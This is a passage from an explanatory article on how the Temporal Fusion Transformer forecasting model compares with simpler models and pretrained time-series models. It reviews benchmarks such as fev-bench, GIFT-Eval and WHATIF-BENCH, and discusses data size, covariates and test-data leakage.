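The tutorial also sets the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.03, about three times the 0.0098 that an automatic search suggested. This choice is puzzling because, according to the tutorial's text, the best value seems slightly lower than the suggestion. Steps that are too large can stop a network from settling on good weights.

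The comparison with the naive forecast probably favored TFT, because the tutorial uses the last six months both to choose the best version of the network during training and to measure its error. The error would probably have been higher on a separate test period. Before concluding that 20,000 samples are too few, a user could rerun the example with a lower learning rate, more passes through the data and several random starts. Rerunning it would take minutes on a laptop.

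### Two kinds of river-flow experiment

*Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, a study of river flow, used much more data. The researchers trained TFT and LSTM networks on nine years of daily records from 531 US catchments (the areas that drain into a river), or about 1.7 million catchment-days. They trained ten networks of each kind and averaged their outputs.

TFT and the LSTM performed almost equally well, with median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies of 0.821 and 0.820. On this measure, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. If plentiful data were enough to make TFT's extra parts useful, the gap should have been larger here. The inputs in this task may also contain little that an LSTM can't already use.

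The researchers repeated the experiment on separate regional datasets for the United States, Brazil, Great Britain, Australia and Chile. TFT's efficiency was slightly better in the first three, marginally worse in Australia and the same in Chile. The regions differ in climate and data quality as well as in size, so the comparison can't show how TFT's performance changes with the amount of training data alone.

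The paper also describes an earlier study in which the same researchers trained a TFT, an LSTM and a plain Transformer for each of 2,610 catchments around the world. TFT forecast streamflow best. The description suggests that each network trained only on its own catchment. If so, TFT outperformed the LSTM when each had a single series to learn from, which would be stronger evidence about small datasets than the 531-catchment experiment.

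### Less data for two other Transformers

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested whether small benchmarks explained the poor results of two other forecasting Transformers, FEDformer and Autoformer. Both models separate a series into a trend and a seasonal part. The researchers used hourly road occupancy data from 862 sensors in the San Francisco area. They trained one version of each model on the full training set (about 12,300 hours) and another on a single year (8,760 hours).

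The entries below are mean squared errors at four horizons.

| Network and training set | 96 hours | 192 hours | 336 hours | 720 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer, full set | 0.587 | 0.604 | 0.621 | 0.626 |
| FEDformer, one year | 0.568 | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.608 |
| Autoformer, full set | 0.613 | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.660 |
| Autoformer, one year | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.650 |

Training on less data lowered the error in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 1% to 3%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a whole year may contain clearer patterns than a longer but incomplete period. They do not recommend using less data, but conclude that the amount of training data did not limit these two networks. A linear model had an error of 0.410 at 96 hours, so the networks' errors could have been much lower.

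This result counts against the general argument that a Transformer will forecast well once it has enough data. It applies only partly to TFT, which has recurrent layers, variable selection and a different kind of attention. The shorter training set still had 71% of the hours and about 7.5 million readings, so the experiment can't show what would happen with two months of data. The horizons of four to 30 days are also longer than the one-day horizon at which TFT did well on similar traffic data.

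A more recent test shows that an attention network doesn't necessarily need many series. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods, including TFT, on datasets with 1, 200 and 287 series of hourly electricity demand. Transformer-based models consistently outperformed established methods, with errors 6.6% to 10.7% lower. The single series covers a whole German control area and has about 70,000 hours for training, so its length may make up for the lack of other series.

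The result for Transformers doesn't show how well TFT did, because the paper groups TFT with recent Transformers in one place and appears to count it among the established methods in another. Hertel and colleagues also found that long input windows, covariates and continuous retraining were important for accuracy. Retraining adds the newest data, which may help more than the same number of hours of older data.

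### The main experiments side by side

| Study | Series and time steps | Covariates | Rivals | Result | Was size varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* | 8 office zones, about 480 to 17,000 steps each | none | N-BEATS, DeepAR, Chronos | TFT close to fine-tuned Chronos on occupancy with long training, behind with little data | yes, with a fixed test period |
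| Nie and colleagues | 515 basins, 10 years | weather, vegetation, soil, terrain | linear regression, LSTM | local linear regressions best overall | yes, but time resolution and target changed too |
| *Chain-structured neural architecture search for financial time series forecasting* | 3 bond datasets, about 4,000 days each | about 1,000 financial features | feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks | TFT gave a constant answer | no |
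| Lim and colleagues, Volatility | 31 indices, about 4,000 training days each | returns, calendar, region | other neural networks | TFT had the lowest error | no |
| PyTorch Forecasting | 350 product and agency pairings, 60 months each | prices, holidays, industry sales and others | repeating the last value | TFT worse in the printed run | no |
| *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* | 531 catchments, 9 training years | weather, catchment attributes | LSTM | almost level | no |
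| Zeng and colleagues | 862 road sensors, 8,760 or about 12,300 hours | calendar | full against shortened training set | less data usually gave slightly lower error | yes, but without TFT |
| Hertel and colleagues | 1, 200 or 287 series, 2 to 11 years of hourly data | weather, holidays | ten methods in all | Transformer-based models ahead of established ones | no, the datasets differ in kind |

None of these experiments compares TFT with a simple trained model over several training lengths and a fixed test period. This comparison would be easy to run on the office data. A linear model that forecasts 24 steps from the last 96 has only 2,304 weights and 24 constants, and takes almost no time to fit. Training it on the same five periods would show whether TFT falls behind only a pretrained model when data are scarce, or behind linear regression as well.

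## How does it compare today with simpler models and pretrained ones?

A pretrained forecasting model such as Chronos moves most of the need for data from the user to the developer. The developer trains one network on a large collection of series. The user gives it the recent history of a new series, called the context, and gets a forecast. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) released a pretraining collection in *GIFT-EVAL* with 4.5 million series and about 230 billion values, roughly 100,000 times the number of readings in TFT's Electricity experiment.

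*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes how most pretrained models can accept any series by cutting it into patches of consecutive time steps and turning each patch into one vector. t0 itself uses patches of 32 steps. Most of these models then process the vectors with a Transformer. The same weights work for hourly electricity and monthly sales. A TFT trained on groceries can't be reused this way, because its embeddings and selection networks are specific to one list of inputs.

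Zero-shot use leaves the pretrained model's weights unchanged. The user needs no training set, but still needs enough context to show the patterns that matter. Two weeks of records from one shop can't show the size of its Christmas peak, however many other shops the network trained on. Fine-tuning continues the training on the user's own series, so it requires a training set, though usually a smaller one than training from scratch does. In the office building described earlier, fine-tuned Chronos outperformed TFT until there were about six months of data.

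### TFT on 100 forecasting tasks

The broadest recent comparison that includes TFT is *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). The latest version has 100 tasks from seven domains, including energy, retail and health, and 46 of the tasks include covariates. The team tested 21 models, moving the forecast date forward through each dataset up to 20 times.

They summarise the results in two ways. Let $E_{rj}$ be the error of model j on task r, with R tasks and M models. The win rate is the chance that model j has a lower error than another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task, counting ties as half:

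$$W_j=\frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k\neq j}\Big(\mathbb{1}(E_{rj}<E_{rk})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(E_{rj}=E_{rk})\Big)$$

The skill score measures how much the model reduces the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same month last year:

$$S_j=1-\Big(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r,\text{naive}}}\Big)^{1/R}$$

Before multiplying, the team limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so that one extreme task can't dominate the result. The formula uses a geometric mean, so a model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another has a skill score of zero. Unlike win rates, skill scores don't depend on which other models are in the comparison.

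The table gives both scores for quantile loss, which the team computes at nine levels from 10% to 90% and scales by the naive forecast's past error. It also gives the skill score for MASE, which measures the error of a single best guess.

| Model | Type | Win rate, quantile loss | Skill, quantile loss | Skill, MASE | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | pretrained | 91.4% | 47.3% | 35.5% | 0.8 |
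| TiRex | pretrained | 83.3% | 42.6% | 30.0% | 0.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | pretrained | 79.6% | 42.2% | 30.2% | 1.9 |
| Chronos-Bolt | pretrained | 67.0% | 38.9% | 26.5% | 0.3 |
| TFT | trained network | 51.4% | 32.2% | 20.5% | 828.8 |
| PatchTST | trained network | 45.9% | 30.1% | 18.4% | 663.6 |
| DeepAR | trained network | 44.2% | 29.1% | 17.5% | 1,113.5 |
| CatBoost | gradient-boosted trees | 34.4% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 29.5 |
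| AutoARIMA | statistical | 41.4% | 21.3% | 11.6% | 20.1 |
| LightGBM | gradient-boosted trees | 31.8% | 21.0% | 21.7% | 3.0 |
| Statistical ensemble | statistical | 45.5% | 20.7% | 16.4% | 146.9 |
| Seasonal naive | no training | 19.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

TFT had the best quantile forecasts of any model that trains on the user's own data. Its quantile loss was about 12% lower than CatBoost's. But on MASE, which measures the error of point forecasts, CatBoost's error was about 4% lower than TFT's. TFT trains directly on quantile loss, which probably explains part of the difference. Someone who only needs a single number for each day could therefore start with boosted trees, which also train much faster.

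The leading pretrained models did better than TFT on both measures. Chronos-2's quantile loss was about 22% lower than TFT's, and its MASE was about 19% lower. Both gaps are large compared with the 7% by which TFT beat its nearest rival in 2019. TFT had a higher win rate than one of the nine pretrained models, Sundial, but a slightly lower skill score.

To check whether such gaps could be due to chance, Shchur and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of the tasks and repeated the comparison on each. The 95% confidence intervals show a significant gap between Chronos-2 and the other models. The intervals for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap heavily, so either could be second best.

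There are two reasons to be a bit cautious. Shchur, Ansari and several of their co-authors also developed Chronos-2. The paper describes a search for good preprocessing settings for the boosted trees but no similar search for TFT, whereas Lim and colleagues tried at least 60 combinations of settings on each dataset. Better tuning of TFT might narrow the gap, although 22% is a lot to recover.

### What does the running time measure?

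TFT's 829 seconds include both training and forecasting, while Chronos-2's 0.8 seconds include only forecasting, since Chronos-2 is already trained. Shchur and colleagues also ran TFT on 16 virtual processor cores and the pretrained models on a graphics processor, so part of the thousandfold gap comes from the hardware. The boosted trees ran on the same kind of machine as TFT, and CatBoost was still 28 times as fast as TFT.

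Scaling the times to 100 series also makes TFT look slower than it would be for a large retailer. The team retrains TFT for every forecast date, then multiplies the total time by 100 and divides it by the number of series and the number of forecast dates. On a task with a single series, a training run of about 8.3 seconds would therefore count as 829 seconds. Of the 100 tasks, 34 have only one series, though many of those contain several variables to forecast. A retailer with 30,000 series would train one TFT for all of them, so the training time per series would be far lower.

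The comparison also depends on how often the model is retrained. A business that retrains every month and forecasts every day trains the model once for about every 30 forecasts, whereas the benchmark counts training time for every forecast. To estimate computing time fairly, the user would have to time both models on the same machine, with the retraining schedule they plan to use.

### Does TFT do worse with short histories?

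Shchur and colleagues also recalculated the scores after grouping the tasks by data frequency (minutes, hours, days, weeks, months, and quarters or years) and giving each of the six groups the same total weight. This raises the share of the 17 monthly, quarterly and yearly tasks from 17% to 33% of the total. More than half of these 17 tasks have a median series length of 84 steps or fewer.

| Model | Skill, equal weight for each task | Skill, equal weight for each group | Win rate, equal weight for each task | Win rate, equal weight for each group |
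|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 44.1% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| TFT | 32.2% | 26.9% | 51.4% | 45.5% |
| CatBoost | 23.0% | 20.5% | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 23.2% | 45.5% | 52.7% |

TFT lost more skill than any other model in this comparison, and the statistical ensemble overtook it on win rate. The two sets of scores are enough for a rough estimate of TFT's skill on the 17 slow tasks. Let F be the average logarithm of the error ratio on the 83 faster tasks and S the average on the slow ones. If F is about the same under both weightings, then for TFT

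$$0.83F+0.17S=\ln 0.678, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}F+\tfrac{1}{3}S=\ln 0.731.$$

The solution is S ≈ −0.01, which means a skill of about 1%, so TFT was hardly better than repeating last year's value. The same calculation gives about 9% for CatBoost, 29% for Chronos-2 and 33% for the statistical ensemble. These figures could be off by several points, because the second weighting also shifts some weight among the 83 faster tasks. That error is too small to explain the difference between TFT and the statistical ensemble.

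This fits the common view that TFT needs a lot of data, but it doesn't show that the amount of data is the cause. When a forecast date left too little history to train a neural network, Shchur and colleagues used the seasonal naive forecast instead, so TFT's skill on those dates is zero by construction. That is a fair way to score a model that can't run, but it doesn't measure how accurate TFT would be if trained on so little data.

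The slow tasks also contain different kinds of data. Twelve of the 17 are economic series, such as national consumption or carbon emissions, and many of these have strong trends. Datasets with short histories can still be large. The monthly version of the M5 retail data has only 58 months per series but 30,490 series, or about 1.8 million values, whereas one quarterly task has 89 series of 36 quarters. Shchur and colleagues publish the scores for every task, so users can look up those that most resemble their own data.

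### Could the pretrained models have seen the answers?

Benchmarks and pretrained models both use public data. If the test period of a benchmark dataset ends up in a model's training data, the model can partly memorise the outcomes it is supposed to forecast, which is called leakage. A TFT trained from scratch on each task doesn't have this problem, because it trains only on data from before the forecast date.

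Shchur and colleagues count training on any part of a benchmark dataset at the same frequency as leakage, even if that part came before the test period. Developers have to report such overlaps themselves. On those tasks, the team replaces the model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt, which had no reported overlap. This affected 10% of the tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and 28% for Moirai-2.0. Chronos-2 had no reported overlap.

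As a check, the team set Moirai-2.0 aside and removed the 10 tasks on which any other model had reported overlap. The remaining models stayed in the same order. Chronos-2's skill was 47.0% and TFT's was 32.6%, so known leakage explains almost none of the gap between them. Undeclared leakage is harder to rule out because nobody can reliably detect it from outside. Forecasts that developers submit before the outcomes exist would settle the question, but collecting enough of them takes months.

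### TFT's place in 2024 and the leaders now

Pretrained models didn't always have such a clear lead. In 2024, Aksu and colleagues compared TFT with 16 other methods on 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. Their benchmark focuses on the series themselves, so none of the pretrained models could use covariates. They tuned the trained networks extensively. Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is similar to an average of the quantile loss over all quantiles. They divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's score. Lower is better, and 1 means no improvement over that forecast.

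| Domain | TFT's average rank | TFT's CRPS | Model with the best average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 4.80 | 0.485 | TFT |
| Web and cloud operations | 5.95 | 0.649 | PatchTST |
| Energy | 7.28 | 0.670 | Moirai-Large |
| Nature | 7.47 | 0.402 | Moirai-Large |
| Economics and finance | 7.83 | 0.848 | Moirai-Large |
| Sales | 8.00 | 0.364 | TimesFM |
| Health care | 8.20 | 0.701 | Chronos-Large |

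TFT ranked first in transport. It also had the lowest CRPS in sales, although its average rank there was 8.00. The top scores in sales were so close (0.364 for TFT and 0.365 for TimesFM) that a small difference could move a model several places. Over all 97 combinations, TFT's average rank was 6.76. PatchTST, another network trained on each dataset, came first with 5.72, and the best pretrained model, Moirai-Large, had 5.99.

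TFT was stronger at longer horizons, with an average rank of about 4.9 on medium and long horizons but 8.2 on short ones. Aksu and colleagues attribute the weakness of Chronos and TimesFM at long horizons to iterated forecasting. Most newer pretrained models output quantiles for many steps at once, as TFT does, so TFT has probably lost much of this advantage.

The leading models have changed quickly since then. In April 2026, IBM Research listed two of its models, FlowState-r1.1 and PatchTST-FM-r1, as leaders in separate categories of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard. At the end of August, Google Research's *TimesFM-3* introduced a model that the company ranks first among pretrained models on both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Three weeks later, Meyer and colleagues reported that their t0-beta ranked third on both benchmarks, with a CRPS on GIFT-Eval within 4% of the best zero-shot model's.

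On fev-bench, t0-beta's skill is 46.7%, 2 points behind the leader and 14.5 points ahead of TFT. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) tests a pretrained model for ordinary tables that had no special training on time series. Even so, when the company turned each series into a table of calendar and seasonal features, the model came sixth of 29 methods on fev-bench, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0.

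These rankings mostly come from developers testing their own models, and the order at the top could change again within weeks. TFT trails the leaders by much more than they differ from one another.

### Covariates are no longer TFT's special advantage

Most early pretrained models ignored covariates, so a shop with planned promotions had a good reason to train a TFT. Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and t0 now accept both observed inputs and known future inputs without retraining.

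In t0, each covariate has its own sequence of patches alongside the target's. The layers alternate between attention along time and attention across the variables, so the vector for a stretch of sales can draw on the vector for promotions over the same days. The user can add or remove a covariate without changing any weights, whereas a TFT would need new weights and retraining.

For known future inputs, t0's attention runs both forward and backward in time, so its forecast for Monday can reflect a promotion planned for a much later date. TFT's mask prevents this. Unlike t0, TFT accepts static covariates, such as the type of shop, which Meyer and colleagues leave to future work.

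A model can learn to use covariates only if its training data contain some, and most public collections contain little besides the target series. Meyer and colleagues therefore added synthetic series that depend on synthetic covariates. The training seems to have worked, since t0-alpha's skill on the 30 fev-bench tasks with known future inputs was 6.3 points higher with covariates than without. On tasks with only observed inputs, the gain was 2.7 points.

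Other models gained about as much or more from covariates. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, Shchur and colleagues found that covariates raised the skill of Chronos-2 from 40.9% to 47.0%, and that of TabPFN-TS, an earlier table-based forecaster, from 34.1% to 42.5%. Quantile loss fell by about 10% and 13%, respectively.

### Did TFT have the same inputs?

TFT may have run without covariates in fev-bench, which matters when comparing it with other models. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) states that the fev-bench baselines, including TFT and CatBoost, had no covariates. The fev-bench paper lists which pretrained models used covariates but doesn't specify TFT's inputs.

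If covariates had cut TFT's loss by 10% to 13% on 42 of the 100 tasks, as they did for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, a rough calculation puts its overall skill at about 35% or 36%, up from 32.2%. That is still below the 38.9% of Chronos-Bolt, which uses no covariates. TFT might gain more on retail data, where promotions and holidays matter most, but it would need several times this gain to match Chronos-2.

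Obermeier and colleagues also ran their own comparison, which is useful because they didn't develop any of the leading models. They collected 54 energy datasets, including electricity demand, district heating and power-grid data. They used Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 zero-shot, with covariates, and compared them with XGBoost, which is another gradient-boosted tree model, and a random forest, which averages many separate decision trees. They tuned and trained XGBoost and the random forest on the full history of each dataset.

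| Model | Training on the dataset | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | none | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2 | none | 0.474 |
| XGBoost | full history | 0.611 |
| Random forest | full history | 0.696 |

The error is the root mean squared error after normalisation. Chronos-2's median error was 23% lower than XGBoost's, although XGBoost had trained on each dataset. The study didn't include TFT, so it can't show where TFT would fall in this table. But the result weakens the argument that a model needs training on local data to use local covariates well.

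Results can be very different when pretrained models have no covariates. Obermeier and colleagues mention an earlier study of electricity prices in five European markets, in which trained machine-learning methods consistently beat every pretrained model used zero-shot. Those pretrained models had no covariates, and electricity prices depend heavily on expected demand and on wind and solar output, so the missing inputs may explain the result as much as the models themselves do.

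### What happens when a covariate takes a new value?

Businesses often want to forecast the effects of decisions they have never made. A shop that has tried discounts of 10% and 20% may want to forecast sales under a 40% discount. Ordinary benchmarks rarely test this, because they contain only the decisions people actually made.

Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WHATIF-BENCH*, built a test of 37,665 tasks from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Tomas Pfister, one of TFT's designers, is a co-author. The team added effects of known size to the simulated series, so they knew exactly how the target should respond to any value of a covariate. Each history contains one or more events in which covariates change for a while. The model must then forecast another event, which either repeats values from the history or goes beyond their range.

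| Model | Skill on repeated values | Skill on new values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high reasoning effort | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Skill here means improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. TS-ICL is a pretrained forecasting model, while Claude and Gemini are general language models that received the numbers as text. Every model did far worse on new values, but the pretrained forecasters kept a large lead over the simple models. TimesFM-3 was 10 points ahead of XGBoost on repeated values and 35 points ahead on new ones.

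The regression models were deliberately basic. They were not tuned, and they predicted the target from the covariates at the same time step, without using its past values. A well-built tree model would probably do better on repeated values, but trees can't extrapolate a trend beyond their training data, so it would still predict new values poorly.

New values were even harder to handle when several covariates changed at once. With five covariates, Claude's skill fell to 19% and TS-ICL's to −12%, while the best pretrained forecaster, a later version of t0, scored 27%. More past events helped, with Chronos-2's skill on new values rising from 6% with the fewest events to 35% with the most. At high effort, the language models took about 270 seconds or more per series, while most of the pretrained forecasters took less than half a second.

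Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, found similar failures in 88,476 series, some simulated and some from rivers and intensive-care patients. They tested six pretrained models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. Error was higher with new covariate values in 52 of 54 comparisons. The worst case was simulated cancer treatment. When a patient's history contained no treatment but the forecast period did, errors were about 24 to 57 times as large as with familiar values.

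Part of this failure is unavoidable. If a patient has never had chemotherapy, that patient's history can't show how chemotherapy affects the tumour. A zero-shot model that receives only this history can only extrapolate from what it learned in pretraining.

A TFT trained on many patients could apply what it learned from those who had chemotherapy to a patient who is just starting it. The same applies to a shop's first big discount, provided that other shops have already tried one. If no shop has offered a 40% discount, TFT has to extrapolate too. For pretrained models, Pan and colleagues similarly suggest finding other series in which the new treatment occurred and giving them to the model as examples. Neither study tested TFT, so its advantage here is plausible but unproven.

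### Can TFT itself be pretrained?

A user could also train TFT on other people's series first and then fine-tune it. *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting* uses this approach for building energy forecasts. The training on synthetic household profiles described earlier applies the same idea to other networks.

A TFT trained on one dataset can transfer to another only if both have the same covariates in the same form, because each input has its own weights. The user also has to describe buildings by shared features, such as floor area and use, instead of ID numbers.

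These conditions are easy to meet within one company or one type of building, but much harder across industries. The source data should also be more varied than the data from the single office zone in the earlier transfer test.

### The case for still training a TFT

TFT is best suited today to datasets with many related series, informative static covariates, and planned events whose effects vary between series. A grocery chain has all of these. Its thousands of series contain far more information than fits into the context of one zero-shot forecast, and a global model can use all of it. Average scores over 100 varied tasks, a third of which have only one series, are weak evidence of how models compare on this kind of data.

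There are also practical reasons to choose TFT. The version Lim and colleagues used for electricity has about 2.4 million parameters, roughly 1% of t0-beta's 256 million. After training, it could run on cheap hardware inside a building or shop. Licences can also rule out a pretrained model. According to the model card in *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, Google Research offers the weights only under a non-commercial licence. TFT's readable weights are a weaker reason to choose it because they can change a lot between training runs.

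Large datasets help pretrained models too. A retail chain with years of records can fine-tune Chronos-2 on them, combining its own data with what the model learned elsewhere. TFT would have to beat that fine-tuned model. No published comparison on a large retail dataset gives TFT and a fine-tuned, covariate-aware model the same inputs and tuning effort.

The order of work has changed for most users since 2019. They can run a zero-shot forecast in seconds and boosted trees in minutes before they start tuning a TFT. If the TFT can't beat them over several past forecast dates with the same covariates, training and maintaining it is hard to justify.
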